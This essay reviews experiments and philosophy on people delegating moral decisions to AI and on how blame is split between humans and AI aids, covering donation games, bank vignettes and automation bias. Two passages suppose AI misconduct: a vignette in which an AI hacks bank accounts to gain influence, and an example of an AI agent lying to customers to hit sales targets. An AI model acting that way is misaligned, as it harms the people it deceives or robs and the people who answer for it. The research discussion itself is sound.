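Participants in the first experiment explained their choices in writing. Of the 68 who delegated to the AI, 30 said it would make a better decision and 13 said they wanted to hand over responsibility. Of the 27 who delegated to a person, only one expected a better decision and 12 wanted to hand over responsibility.

According to these answers, people chose the AI for its judgment and the human to avoid the decision, but they knew nothing about how good this AI's judgment was. Hüholt and Szech suspect that "it will decide better" is a respectable reason people give themselves for avoiding an unpleasant choice. They compare this to "moral wiggle room", a term from a 2007 paper by Dana and others for ambiguity that lets people serve their own interests and still think well of themselves.

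The second experiment tested this suspicion. All participants, including those who could delegate only to a person, rated the AI's ability using statements such as "AI can make good moral decisions". Participants who could delegate to the AI gave it 2.81 out of 5 when the donation was real and 2.63 when it was hypothetical. Those who could delegate only to a person gave it 2.47 in both cases. Because the experimenters assigned these conditions at random, earlier opinions of AI are unlikely to explain the differences. The ratings were highest among people who could hand a real decision to the AI, and these people had the most reason to want it to be capable.

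The effect is small, and even 2.81 is below the midpoint of the scale. It may also not come from a wish to avoid responsibility, because researchers who offer to let an AI allocate real money may seem to vouch for it. The ratings of the AI's mind are some evidence against this explanation. An endorsement might make the AI seem more competent, but participants offered the AI did not rate it better at planning or foresight when the donation was real. They rated it slightly more capable of feelings such as compassion and guilt (1.83 against 1.70), which people usually say machines lack when they object to machines making moral decisions.

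The change was weakest for the statement closest to relative trust, that an AI could make a better decision "than I can". Across both types of delegate, its difference between real and hypothetical donations was not quite significant (p = .072), although the paper's text describes all three statements' differences as significant. The clearest rise was in the general belief that AI can make good moral decisions. The experiment is therefore better evidence that people raise their opinion of AI than that they change how they compare it with themselves, which is what Dzindolet's account depends on.

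A flattering belief about an AI lasts longer if nobody looks into how the AI decides. In two other experiments, with 393 and 492 participants, Hüholt showed people an AI's decision and then let them open an explanation. Most opened it, but those motivated to defend their existing attitudes did so less, particularly when the AI had decided differently than they would have. These participants had not delegated anything, so it is uncertain whether people who do delegate avoid explanations in the same way.

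People also seem willing to follow moral advice given without reasons. *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (2025) reports that participants followed such advice as readily as advice with reasons, and suggests that advice offers an easy escape from a dilemma. The experiment measured moral judgments rather than motives, so the wish to escape is an interpretation. Participants may instead have found the reasons unconvincing.

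### Keeping more of the $10

The donors in Karlsruhe had nothing to gain except relief. Tontrup and Sprigman added a financial temptation in their 2025 study, *Strategic Delegation of Moral Decisions to AI*. Their participants played a dictator game, in which an "Allocator" divides $10 with a Recipient who has no say. About 35% of Allocators chose to involve ChatGPT, although this made the experiment take much longer.

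They handed over the transfer itself, since ChatGPT gave the Recipient the code needed to collect the payment. In a control condition, an ordinary computer program did the same job under the same rules. The program separated the two people as much as ChatGPT did, but it was less likely to seem like an agent that could be responsible.

Allocators who involved ChatGPT gave significantly less. They had chosen to involve it, so they may have differed from the others to begin with. But prosocial people, who would normally give more, were the most likely to involve it. If ChatGPT had made no difference, its users should therefore have been more generous, if anything. (Some of them may have been generous people who wanted to keep more on this occasion and looked for help.)

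Tontrup and Sprigman also found that allocators who held the AI more responsible for the transfer were more likely to involve it. This would be expected if people look for an agent to share the blame, or if they involve the AI for some other reason and then find it convenient to hold it responsible.

By contrast, early results from Inês Terrucha and Nils Köbis, reported in RC Trust's *When cooperation is handed to an algorithm* (2026), show that people made more prosocial choices in a dictator game when they delegated to an AI than when they played themselves. In three other games that depend on cooperation, delegation made people less cooperative. Participants had to commit themselves in advance by giving the AI its rules, goals, training data or prompts, whereas Tontrup and Sprigman's AI only delivered the result. Across all four games, people delegated again more often if delegating had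 earned them more money, so profit can explain some delegation without any wish to feel less responsible.

### The moral cost of asking

Tontrup and Sprigman attribute their result to moral cost, the discomfort of seeing oneself, or being seen, as someone who does wrong. In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (2025), Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues varied how openly people had to ask for dishonesty. Participants reported ten die rolls and earned one cent per point, so lying could earn them more. When they reported the rolls themselves, 95% were honest. About 75% were honest when they had to give a machine an explicit rule for each number, about 50% when they chose its training examples, and about 15% when they set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit".

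The last figure looks worse than it is because only one of the dial's seven settings counted as honest. But the main results held when the researchers analysed the reported numbers instead. Vague instructions seem to have made cheating easier because people didn't have to state the lie explicitly.

This did not make delegation itself more attractive. When another 801 people could choose whether to delegate, about half did so with every method, although Köbis and colleagues had expected more to delegate when the instructions were vaguer. It also made little difference whether people delegated to a machine or a person. People who wrote instructions in ordinary language asked humans and machines to cheat on the die rolls about equally often. In a tax task, they asked machines to declare slightly less of their income (82.9%, against 85.0% for humans). Questions about moral emotions showed no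 clear pattern, so any change in how wrong cheating felt is inferred from what people did.

### Whether others punish less

People who delegate a decision may want to avoid other people's blame as well as their own. In *Hiding Behind Machines*, Feier, Gogoll and Uhl (2022) tested whether delegating to a machine helps them do so. In 2019, they had 149 participants at a German university solve ten logic puzzles, then choose whether their own answers or a delegate's would determine another participant's bonus. The delegate was either another person or an algorithm programmed to perform as well as the people in the room, and participants saw a chart of its errors.

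The people whose bonuses were at stake could raise or lower the decider's pay by up to 40 points (€4). They set an amount in advance for each possible choice and outcome. The average amounts were all positive, so "punishment" here mostly means a smaller reward.

| Average reward, in points | Own work, success | Delegated, success | Own work, failure | Delegated, failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human delegate | 20.28 | 20.94 | 7.29 | 8.26 |
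| Machine delegate | 23.78 | 27.00 | 8.53 | 12.96 |

After a failure, deciders who had used a machine received 4.43 points more than if they had failed on their own, a significant difference (p = .041). With a human delegate, the difference was 0.97 points and not significant. Feier and colleagues conclude that machines may help people evade punishment.

The evidence is thin, because the claim depends on 4.43 being reliably larger than 0.97, and a rough calculation from the published figures suggests that it is not. Participants also gave 3.22 points more for using a machine when it *succeeded*. That difference wasn't significant either, but if it is real, people may just have liked the choice of a machine, regardless of the outcome.

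Deciders did not take advantage of the leniency. Of those who could delegate to the machine, 56.2% did, compared with 46.1% of those who could delegate to the human, which is not a significant difference. People who thought they had made more errors delegated more, whether the delegate was a machine or a human. That supports Dzindolet's idea of relative trust, at least for a task with right answers and a delegate whose record is known. The experiment did not measure how responsible anyone felt.

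Leib and colleagues found no such advantage for AI advice over human advice in their larger experiment. They also cite a 2023 study by Aschauer and others in which experienced managers who wanted to share responsibility preferred human advisers. A manager who expects an inquiry may want a colleague who can answer for the advice, but someone who only wants to stop thinking about a painful choice does not need one.

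Delegating a decision to AI can appeal to people even when it gives them no excuse to offer others. In the games in *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions*, participants handed 41% of their decisions to a language model when the other player could not tell they had done so, and they therefore had little reason to expect that player to blame the model.

### Earlier findings of aversion

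In 2018, Bigman and Gray reported that people object to machines making moral decisions in driving, law, medicine and war, even when the decisions turn out well. People objected because they thought machines can't fully think or feel. In *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap* (Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues, 2026), 7,651 participants still considered an algorithm's sentencing, bail and arbitration decisions less fair than a human's.

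The Karlsruhe results conflict with this less than they seem to. At least 70% of participants kept the decision in every condition, so most did not want an AI to make it. They were even less willing to hand it to another participant, who, unlike a judge or doctor, had no special claim to decide.

The participants' roles also differed, because the donors had a burden to hand over and those who evaluated court decisions had none. Hüholt and Szech describe a 2024 study by Freisinger and Schneider that compared roles within one fictional decision about layoffs. People deciding on their own behalf were more inclined to delegate to AI than people deciding for someone else, and in interviews their main reason was relief from responsibility. The people affected by such decisions preferred a human to make them. At the bank, an officer might welcome leaving a refusal to the AI model, while the applicant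 would want a human to decide.

Real money also matters, but it can't fully explain the preference for the AI over a person, which was 14 percentage points when the donation was real and still 5 when it was hypothetical.

An earlier experiment by Gogoll and Uhl (2018) does not fit these findings. Its participants also made decisions with real money at stake for someone else, but they were strongly averse to using an algorithm, even though the task was mathematical and a machine should have been easy to trust. Third parties also gave smaller rewards to people who delegated to a machine. The aversion disappeared when Feier and colleagues switched to visual puzzles and showed participants how well the algorithm performed, though either change could have been the reason. Expected disapproval may also matter. The donors in Karlsruhe faced no one who could reward or punish them, and because the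 dilemma had no right answer, nobody could show that they had been wrong to delegate.

### From responsibility to trust

Studies of ordinary advice usually treat trust as the cause and felt responsibility as the effect. The Karlsruhe experiment shows how responsibility could instead affect trust, since participants rated the AI more highly when they were given a real responsibility that they could pass to it. Among participants offered the AI, those who delegated rated its ability about 1.1 points higher than those who decided for themselves, and rated their own responsibility 1.0 point lower. That correlation alone is not enough to establish that trust in the AI made people feel less responsible.

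By a rough calculation, this could explain about 0.6 points of the 1.1-point difference. Real stakes raised the average rating by 0.18 points, and about 30% of participants delegated, so if only the delegators changed their opinion, they raised their ratings by about 0.6 points on average. The rest of the difference would come from people who thought well of AI from the start and delegated for that reason, as the usual account of trust predicts. If people who kept the decision also came to think better of the AI, the delegators' own change was smaller.

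Measuring trust twice could show whether people delegate to AI because they trust it or come to trust it because they want to shed responsibility. Loan officers would rate the AI model before learning that they could hand a decision to it, and again after choosing whether to do so. If trust comes first, the early ratings should predict who delegates. If the wish to shed responsibility comes first, officers who delegate should rate the model higher the second time, and the increase should be larger when a refusal means a family loses a house than when the file is only for practice.

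The bank may also be able to limit how much officers overrate the model by showing them its error rate next to their own each week. An officer who knows only that the model is "AI" is freer to believe it is better than it is when that belief makes a refusal easier.

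## Why an AI partner is sometimes blamed and sometimes spared

People who leave a decision to an AI so that they feel less responsible have to treat it, at least for a while, as something that can take responsibility. Whether they do depends on their beliefs about machines, particularly about how freely a machine acts and whether it could have acted otherwise. Observers draw on the same beliefs when they judge a loan officer and her AI model. In some experiments people readily blame the AI, and in others they blame the person who worked with it instead.

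### Four experiments at an imaginary bank

Nyilasy and colleagues found that people hold an AI less responsible than a human in the same position. In four experiments, 1,801 participants were given a story about a bank employee who assesses loan applications in a team with either an AI system or a colleague. An audit finds that the team made a mistake, but participants were not told which member caused it. They divided the responsibility on a slider from 0 to 100. Some imagined that they were the employee, and others judged the employee as observers.

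| Experiment (participants) | Viewpoint | Mistake | Employee's share, AI partner | Employee's share, human partner | Effect size (d) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (302) | Employee | Discrimination | 47.81 | 40.81 | 0.24 |
| 2 (602) | Observer | Falsified finances | 64.59 | 51.42 | 0.71 |
| 2 | Observer | Wrong file numbers | 64.96 | 53.83 | 0.60 |
| 3 (296) | Employee | Loans too large to repay | 58.85 | 48.49 | 0.52 |
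| 4 (601) | Employee | Discrimination | 55.64 | 45.30 | 0.46 |
| 4 | Observer | Discrimination | 64.10 | 55.08 | 0.40 |

The effect size d is the difference between the two averages in standard deviations. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium.

The paper describes the slider in the first experiment as running from "I am not responsible" to "I am responsible", but the questionnaire in its appendix labels one end "You" and the other with the partner's name. Because the slider with these labels divides responsibility between the two, the average of 47.81 left about 52 points with the AI, compared with about 59 for a human colleague. In the later experiments, the person working with an AI received more than half of the responsibility.

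Participants in the first experiment also disagreed widely about how responsible an AI partner was, which the averages don't show. The standard deviation of their answers was 33 with an AI partner and 24 with a human partner. Answers spread evenly along the slider would have given about 29, so many participants with an AI partner must have put most of the responsibility on themselves or most of it on the AI.

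The second experiment compared a serious mistake with a minor one. In the serious version, the team falsified clients' financial information and lent them more than they could repay. In the minor version, it mixed up file numbers, and another team had to work overtime. The seriousness of the mistake made no significant difference to how participants split the responsibility. But the slider measured only shares, so participants may still have blamed both members more for the serious mistake.

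Nyilasy and colleagues argue that their effect is especially surprising because it is strong enough to overcome self-serving bias, the tendency to take credit for successes and blame failures on something else. But their fourth experiment suggests that the bias was about as strong with an AI partner as with a human one. Participants who imagined being the employee gave themselves 8.5 points less than observers gave the employee when the partner was an AI, and 9.8 points less when the partner was human.

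### Autonomy, minds and punishment

Nyilasy and colleagues argue that people spare the AI because it seems to lack autonomy, meaning freedom to choose among different actions. People see it as working within limits that others have set, they argue, and so look for the person who could have questioned or overruled it. In the second experiment, participants also used sliders to rate whether the employee or the partner had more freedom, for example more "independence in deciding things". A score of 50 meant equal freedom. The employee scored about 71 when the partner was an AI and 53 when the partner was another employee.

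Statistically, perceived autonomy accounted for 5.3 of the 12.2 points by which an AI partner raised the employee's share. The remaining 6.8 points had some other cause. Even the 5.3 may be too high, because participants judged autonomy after assigning responsibility and may have wanted to give consistent answers. Both sets of questions also used the same kind of slider.

Part of the remainder could come from the questions the researchers asked. In the last three experiments, the responsibility score is an average of three answers: whom the outcome mainly depended on, who was most responsible, and who should take most of the punishment. Nobody can fine or dismiss an AI model, so participants may have assigned more of the punishment to the human. A participant who rated the human and the AI equally on the first two questions but assigned all the punishment to the human would produce a score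 of 67, slightly more than observers gave. The first experiment asked only about responsibility, and it found the smallest effect. The three answers tended to rise and fall together, but they could still have had very different averages, which anyone could check in the researchers' published data.

The experiments also tested two other explanations and found little support for either. The first was that working with an AI threatens people's self-worth, so they accept blame to show that they still matter. In the third experiment, an AI partner did not make participants feel significantly more devalued, and those who felt more devalued accepted less responsibility. The second was that people divide responsibility according to how well they think their partner can tell right from wrong, understand feelings, remember things and make plans. In the fourth experiment, participants rated the AI about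 3.6 out of 7 on these abilities and the human colleague between 4.6 and 5.0, but these ratings did not predict how they divided the responsibility.

The experiments have important limits. Participants only imagined the mistakes, and nobody risked a job or a reputation by accepting blame. The researchers did not preregister the studies, which means they did not publish their analysis plans in advance. All the stories take place in a bank and present the AI as a member of a team that decides together, so the results may not apply to an AI that only advises. Nyilasy and colleagues expect the effect to reverse if people learn that the AI has broad authority or that the employee must follow a fixed procedure.

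### When the AI chooses how to act

Carro and Lagnado directly varied the AI's autonomy in their stories about hacked bank accounts. Each story makes clear who did what. The table shows how much observers blamed the party that gave the instruction and the party that carried it out, on separate scales from 0 to 100.

| Story | Blame for the one who instructs | Blame for the one who hacks |
|---|---|---|
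| Person tells AI to hack | 87 (person) | 47 (AI) |
| AI tells person to hack | 57 (AI) | 87 (person) |
| Person asks AI only for money | 50 (person) | 74 (AI) |
| AI asks person only for money | 25 (AI) | 94 (person) |

Observers blamed a human more than an AI in every position. For obeying an order to hack, the difference was 40 points. It was only 20 when the hacker had chosen the crime independently. People therefore seem to make a large allowance for a machine that follows orders and a smaller one for a machine that chose to do wrong. (The difference may also have shrunk because the person was already close to the top of the scale.)

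In another story, the AI also set its own goal. It decided that money would give it more influence in society, so it hacked the accounts. Setting a goal involves much more autonomy than choosing how to carry out a request, but observers blamed the AI no more (73 points, compared with 74). They blamed the user almost as much as before (49 points), although the goal was no longer the user's.

So autonomy mattered only up to a point. One reason may be that the stories also changed who broke the law. Both the user and the AI break it when the user orders the hacking, but only the AI does when the user just asks for money. Observers may have blamed the AI more because it had become the only wrongdoer, and its decision to seek power didn't change that. *Who's to Blame?*, by Meier, Wylie and Laham, tested the effect of breaking a norm when a human and a machine act independently. In its first two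 studies, people blamed an agent more if it had broken the norm, and the difference was about the same for humans and machines.

Describing an AI as separate components can also reduce how much people blame its user. In their last experiment, Carro and Lagnado described the AI as a language model that planned the hacking and a tool that carried it out. When the user had asked only for money, blame for the user was 28, compared with 50 when the AI was a single system. The user had done the same thing in both cases, and the separate rating scales meant that blaming one party did not require blaming another less. However, the two groups took part in different experiments and had average ages of about 38 and 45, so they may have differed in other ways too. When the user had ordered the hacking, describing the AI as two components made little difference.

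People sometimes blame an AI about as much as a person in the same role. In *Cause and Blame Attribution to AI and Human Agents*, Qiao, Belkin and Lagnado asked 298 participants to judge AI and human therapists in cases with bad outcomes. According to Carro and Lagnado's summary, participants attributed similar levels of causality and blame to both. Both kinds of therapist have a defined duty to the patient, which might make observers less likely to decide that the AI was only following instructions.

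### A tool that receives credit

Longin and colleagues studied an AI assistant that only warns a driver, a less dramatic role than the AI has in the hacking stories. They wanted to know whether people hold even a simple assistant responsible. Their 746 participants read about a driver who crashed or avoided a crash. The assistant was either active or inactive, and it communicated by voice or by vibrating the steering wheel. Participants then rated how much they agreed that the driver and the assistant were responsible, on separate scales from −100 to 100.

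After a crash, participants rated the driver 28 points less responsible when the assistant was active than when it was inactive, and the assistant 47 points more responsible. When the driver avoided a crash, activating the assistant lowered the driver's rating by 43 points and raised the assistant's by 137. Participants rated the active assistant as responsible as the driver for a good outcome but 68 points less responsible for a bad one. The driver's rating hardly depended on the outcome when the assistant was active.

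Participants held the assistant responsible even though they consistently called it a tool, and people do not usually hold tools responsible. Its voice didn't explain this, since participants rated its responsibility about the same when it only made the steering wheel vibrate.

A follow-up study with 194 participants replaced the AI with an ordinary warning device, in crash stories only. The device's responsibility rating was slightly lower when it was active, whereas the AI's had risen by 47 points, so the label "AI" probably matters. The evidence that only an AI reduces the driver's responsibility is weaker, because the driver's rating was still 17 points lower when the ordinary device was active. Longin and colleagues report this difference as not significant, but their confidence interval, from about 6 to 29 points, excludes zero and overlaps with the interval for the AI.

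It is also unclear why the assistant received more credit than blame. Longin and colleagues cite earlier research in which people held human advisers more responsible for good outcomes than for bad ones. They also suggest that people apply a stricter standard for blame than for credit, and that a machine without intentions doesn't meet it. A simpler explanation is that an assistant that gives a warning has done its job even if the driver then crashes, so it deserves some credit when the warning works and little blame when the driver doesn't act on it. A loan model that recommends a wrongful refusal has made the mistake itself, so people might be less lenient toward it.

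### Explanations and a poisoned friend

If people blame an AI because they don't understand its decisions, explaining them could change who they blame. Mara, Leichtmann and colleagues (2024), in *Moral reasoning in a digital age*, tested this in two experiments with 911 people. Participants decided which mushrooms in photographs were edible, with recommendations from an AI app. For some participants, the app also explained its classifications, for example by highlighting the important parts of the photograph or showing similar mushrooms.

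Participants classified the mushrooms themselves, but the harm was hypothetical. Afterwards, they imagined that they had followed a wrong recommendation and given a friend a poisonous mushroom. They then rated, from 1 to 7, how much they blamed themselves and the AI.

In the first experiment, participants who had seen explanations blamed the AI less (3.72) than those who had not (4.15). One possible reason is that explanations give users a chance to notice a mistake, which makes it harder to use the AI as a scapegoat. If participants had moved blame from the AI to themselves, they should have blamed themselves more, but the difference in self-blame was not significant (5.53 compared with 5.34). In the second experiment, which tested three kinds of explanation separately, none significantly reduced blame on the AI. The first result may have been due to chance, or it may depend on combining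 highlighted regions with example photographs, as the first experiment did.

The second experiment is more useful as evidence about scapegoating. On average, participants blamed themselves (4.74) and the AI (4.63) about equally, the developers somewhat less (4.27) and the friend least (3.70). Participants' ratings of their own blame and the AI's had a correlation of .01. If people blamed the AI to spare themselves, those who blamed it more should have blamed themselves less. A slider like the one in the bank experiments could not have revealed this lack of correlation.

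A correlation of zero doesn't rule out scapegoating. Some participants said that everyone who contributes to an accident is partly to blame, and others said that nobody is. These participants would rate everyone high or everyone low, which could hide a tendency among the rest to blame one party less when they blame another more. However, few participants described themselves as victims of the app.

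Participants' other answers fit the idea that blame depends on what someone could have done. Those who thought they could have recognised the mistake blamed themselves slightly more (a correlation of .17), and those who considered the AI responsible for its actions blamed it more (.30). But believing that the AI had free will or a mind of its own was almost unrelated to blaming it (.02 and .01). Mara and colleagues describe an indirect link, because people who credited the AI with a mind also tended to call it responsible. Given the direct correlations, this link seems to matter little in practice.

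### Excusing oneself but not others

*Responsibility gaps and self-interest bias* (Dong and Bocian, 2024) gives better evidence that people use an AI as an excuse. In one of its three experiments, 587 people judged a decision about how to share $10 with a stranger. Before the decision, an AI adviser called Delphi had said whether keeping $8 was ethical. Participants imagined that either they or someone called Riley had made the decision, and rated the decider from −50 (very bad, or deserving much blame) to 50.

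When the decider kept $8 with Delphi's approval, participants rated themselves −11.6 on average and Riley −20.8. When Delphi had called the choice unethical, they judged themselves more harshly than Riley (−18.2 compared with −12.9). Delphi's approval therefore made participants more lenient only towards themselves. They judged Riley more harshly when Delphi approved than when it disapproved, so the approval probably didn't just convince them that keeping $8 was acceptable.

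In another experiment, participants imagined that a car in self-driving mode hit a pedestrian after its owner had chosen an aggressive driving style. They judged themselves as the owner only 3.4 points more leniently than they judged another owner. The published analysis treats several ratings from each person as independent, so this difference is less certain than it appears. Participants thought the car was somewhat more capable of sensing and acting for itself when they imagined owning it (3.9 out of 7, compared with 3.5). Like the donors who thought better of an AI that could make a real decision for them, they may have adjusted their beliefs about the machine to suit themselves.

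Dong and Bocian conclude that people attribute responsibility to AI for their own wrongdoing but not for other people's. However, they inferred this from how capable the car seemed and whether Delphi had approved, rather than asking participants how responsible the AI was. They also did not include a human adviser, so a friend's approval might have been just as good an excuse. That would fit the bank experiments, where people protected themselves about equally with a human or an AI partner.

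### Which conflicts disappear

Much of the disagreement about whether AI raises or lowers human responsibility arises because studies compare AI with different things. The table shows the main results side by side, including some from earlier sections.

| AI compared with | Study | Who judged | Outcome | Decision | Responsibility of the person with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deciding alone | Kirchkamp and Strobel | Users | Chosen by users | Real money | Probably lower |
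| No advice | Salatino and colleagues | Users | Varied | Simulated | Lower |
| Inactive assistant | Longin and colleagues | Observers | Good or bad | Imagined | Lower |
| AI that leaves more choice | Faas and colleagues | Users | Bad | Simulated | Lower with no choice left |
| AI that does less | Liu and Li | Observers | Bad | Imagined | Lower |
| Human colleague | Nyilasy and colleagues | Both | Bad | Imagined | Larger share |
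| Human co-decider | Kirchkamp and Strobel | Users | Chosen by users | Real money | No clear difference |
| Human expert | Tolmeijer and colleagues | Users | No clear failure | Simulated | No difference |

The loss of felt responsibility in the drone and military experiments is consistent with the bank experiments, because only the bank experiments compared an AI with a human colleague. A newer experiment, described in PsyPost's *The bystander effect applies to virtual agents new psychology research shows*, compared working with an artificial partner, called Bobby, to working alone. Participants had to stop a circle from growing before they lost points, and Bobby could also stop it. They then rated their control over the outcome, which is close to a sense of agency but not the same as blame.

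The findings of Brailsford, Vetere and Velloso (2025) look like a more direct contradiction. Their 321 participants, as actors or observers, judged decisions shared by a human and an AI, and overall tended to hold the AI more responsible. That agrees with the first bank experiment, where the AI received slightly more than half of the responsibility but still less than a colleague would have. In the other three, the human received more than half, and the wording about punishment may partly explain the disagreement.

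The last three rows of the table are harder to reconcile because they all compare a machine with a human partner. Their results may again differ because of the scale. In Tolmeijer and colleagues' study, participants felt equally responsible with either expert, but rated the human expert's responsibility at 4.39 out of 7 and the AI's at 2.64. If they had rated their own at 4.5 in both cases, dividing a fixed total in the same proportions would have given them a 51% share with the human and 63% with the AI. That 12-point increase is about as large as the increases at the imaginary bank, even though participants felt no more responsible with the AI than with the human.

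The bank experiments may therefore show that people hold an AI less responsible than a colleague, without showing that they hold the human more responsible. Nyilasy and colleagues assume that they do when they call the effect "AI-induced human responsibility". Repeating the experiments with a separate rating for each member would easily settle the question.

Another possibility is that the effect appears mainly when people imagine a decision. Promberger and Baron's participants imagined medical choices and expected a physician to relieve them of more responsibility than a computer program would. Participants in the studies in the last two rows of the table made real decisions. So did those in the donation experiments, who felt about equally responsible whether they could delegate to an AI or to a person. But these studies also used separate scales, so nobody can yet tell whether the scales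 or the real decisions explain the different results.

### Which conflicts remain

Studies still disagree about whether people blame a machine more when it seems human. Scimex's *We're more likely to blame AI for moral misdeeds* reports that people blamed an AI more for wrongs such as racist photo labels when they thought it had a more human-like mind. The researcher sometimes encouraged this impression by giving the AI a name, an age, a height and a hobby. Participants who had to divide blame also tended to assign less of it to the company, but this is weak evidence that they excused the company, because giving more points to the AI left fewer for others.

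In *Low-rank human-like agents are trusted more and blamed less*, Gall and Stanton found that people playing a simulated air-traffic control game trusted a human-like teammate more and blamed it less if it had a low rank. More trust went with less blame here, which bears on the idea that people resent a trusted machine when it fails. Only 31 people took part, though, and a low rank may excuse a teammate as it would a junior employee. Human likeness could then increase blame when it suggests that a machine understands what it is doing, but make little difference when the machine's role gives it no authority.

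Very little is known about how much credit people take for their own AI-assisted decisions. The bank experiments include only mistakes, and Longin and colleagues' participants were observers. If the usual self-serving bias applies, a loan officer whose AI model finds a reliable borrower should claim more credit than observers would give her. In Dong and Bocian's experiment, people judged themselves more favourably than Riley for an equal split, whatever Delphi had advised, but they had only imagined being generous.

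Users and observers may also disagree about what counts as being able to act otherwise. *The existence of manual mode increases human blame for AI mistakes* reports that observers blame a person more for an AI's mistake if the person could in theory have taken control, even if they had no time or ability to do so, as in a sudden crash of a self-driving car. ACSH's *The Illusion of Control* adds that having this option seems to reduce blame for the AI and its manufacturer. Participants who oversaw the simulated drone could formally reject everything the system offered, but those with only one action left still felt less responsible. An officer with 200 files and an "overrule" button may likewise feel that she had no real choice about a wrongful refusal, while the applicant sees only that the officer could have pressed the button.

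## When blaming the system is justified

The officer feels she had no real choice, while the applicant blames her for not pressing "overrule", and they cannot both be right. Deciding between them requires an argument about what makes blame fair, not just a survey of how many people side with each. The officer's defence that the model is to blame needs such an argument too, starting with whether a model can deserve blame.

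### Whether an aid can be responsible

*Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025), a handbook chapter, argues that praise and punishment make sense only if they can affect the one who receives them. Today's machines feel nothing, so on this view it would be absurd to hold them responsible. (Feeling is not enough either, since a dog feels pain but nobody holds it responsible when its tail knocks over a vase.)

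The chapter does not rule out that machines might feel something one day. If a scientist replaced a person's nerve cells one at a time with microchips that did exactly the same job, and the person could still feel pain at the end, then being made of silicon would not in itself prevent feeling.

Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, gives a different reason. On this view, responsible agents treat their actions as their own commitments and act for their own reasons. A language model turns an input into probabilities for possible outputs, and the software draws one at random. If it draws "refuse" when it could have drawn "approve", Keshet attributes the result to chance rather than choice. The randomness alone proves little, since a person's brain may also be partly random, so the argument depends mostly on the claim that a model has no commitments or reasons of its own.

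In *Moral Agency without Consciousness*, Semler (2025) argues that an entity without consciousness could act, have moral concepts, and understand and respond to moral reasons, and could therefore be morally responsible. This contradicts the chapter's condition about feeling, but it gives little reason to blame a loan model that turns income figures into a score without any concept of fairness.

The philosopher Hannah Altehenger and co-authors make the best case for a lesser form of responsibility. They argue that some AI systems can be blameworthy in the "attributability" sense, in which agents are to blame for behaviour that shows the quality of their will, such as ill will or indifference towards others. An AI agent that lies to customers to meet a sales target might qualify, if it really has something like desires. A loan applicant could say that the machine had treated them badly, but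 could not expect it to make amends, and the people who built and used it would be no less to blame. This kind of blame suits an agent with goals better than an aid that only predicts who will repay a loan.

*Asymmetric Communication* (2026) treats responsibility as a standing that people confer on one another when they keep track of who is committed to what. It rejects the assumption that whether a system can be blamed depends on its capacities. But if people could grant this standing to machines, companies would have an interest in encouraging them to. Wasserziehr warns in *Don't blame AI for its mistakes* that treating AI as a moral agent makes it easier for its creators to dodge responsibility.

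### What "the system is to blame" can mean

The phrase usually makes most sense as shorthand for the claim that the aid's recommendation was wrong and helped cause the outcome, leaving open which people were at fault. The developer may have trained the loan model on too few self-employed applicants, the seller may have advertised an accuracy that nobody had tested, or the bank may have used the model for a kind of loan it was not built to assess. Tolmeijer and colleagues' participants seem to have reasoned this way when they held the AI's programmer and seller partly responsible.

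*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes a case where blaming the system was fair. In the 1980s, a computerised radiation machine called the Therac-25 gave massive overdoses in six known accidents. If a technician quickly typed a certain incorrect series of commands, the machine delivered radiation but displayed an error suggesting it had not, so the technician gave another dose. The technicians could learn of the fault only from patients who felt pain. A newspaper headline blamed a "Computer Mistake", and the lawsuits were against the manufacturer.

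Responsibility is harder to assign when many people contribute to an outcome. The handbook chapter gives the example of the Herald of Free Enterprise, a ferry that capsized off Belgium in 1987, killing nearly 200 people. The crew member who should have closed the doors was asleep, nobody checked that they were closed, and the ship's design had weaknesses. It is difficult to say how responsible each person was, but that does not mean nobody was responsible.

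### Trust as an excuse

The knowledge condition is a better defence for the officer than blaming a machine. She is to blame only if she knew, or should have known, that she might be wronging the applicant. If she had good reason to trust the model, she had good reason to think the refusal was correct, so she did not meet this condition.

The handbook chapter accepts part of this. It gives the example of a soldier who sends a drone to find a terror suspect, assesses the result and gives the order to fire. The drone has picked out the wrong person because of a manufacturing fault. Most people would consider this soldier less responsible than one who had used a pistol, because the false information came from the drone.

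But ignorance excuses people only if they had no duty to know better. A driver who runs a red light cannot escape blame by saying they never learned the rule. Losing control also doesn't excuse someone who knowingly took the risk of losing it. In another of the chapter's examples, a driver with epilepsy has a seizure and injures a cyclist. The driver could do nothing during the seizure, but knew of the danger and decided to drive. Similarly, an officer who has no reason to doubt a particular refusal may be to blame for deciding months ago to stop opening files.

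This reply works only if the earlier decision was wrong. Suppose the model makes 1 mistake in 200 files and the officer, working alone, would make 10. Trusting the model then exposes applicants to less risk than ignoring it would, so her earlier decision to trust it was not wrong. According to the chapter, people who take a risk are responsible for what comes of it, but a responsible person is only a rightful *candidate* for blame or punishment, and neither has to follow.

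It also matters who made the earlier decision. In the chapter's main examples, the user decides to put a self-driving car on the road or an autonomous weapon into battle. At the bank, managers bought the model and made the rules, while the officer decided only how carefully to check its recommendations. The reply may therefore support blaming the managers before blaming her.

Some people who follow an aid cannot excuse themselves by blaming it, because they never trusted it. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) mentions a survey of Canadian judges and lawyers, many of whom doubted that risk-assessment tools could predict behaviour reliably but still preferred to use them because the tools reduced the personal and professional risks of a decision. An officer who talks herself into admiring the model because she dreads refusing a family is in a similar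 position, since wanting to avoid the decision is no evidence that the model is accurate.

Kiener argues in *AI and Responsibility* that people who did everything right must still answer for a harm if they caused it and had a duty to guard against that kind of harm. Kiener discusses the philosopher Bernard Williams's famous case of a lorry driver who runs over a child through sheer bad luck. Nobody should blame the driver, but it would be callous to tell the parents that the death had nothing to do with him. An answer can be short, perhaps an acknowledgement and an assurance that the person took care. On this view, reasonable trust can free the officer from blame, but she and the bank still owe the applicant an explanation.

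### Negligence and deference

Jovchevski and colleagues judge a person who followed a bad recommendation by what the person did with the evidence against it. In "weak" automation bias, the person follows the recommendation without consulting readily accessible contrary evidence. The researchers compare this to negligence, because the person should have known better, given their role and what they could easily have found out. In "strong" automation bias, the person looks at the contrary evidence and follows the recommendation anyway. The researchers call this deference, by which they mean treating another's judgment as more credible than one's own simply because of its source.

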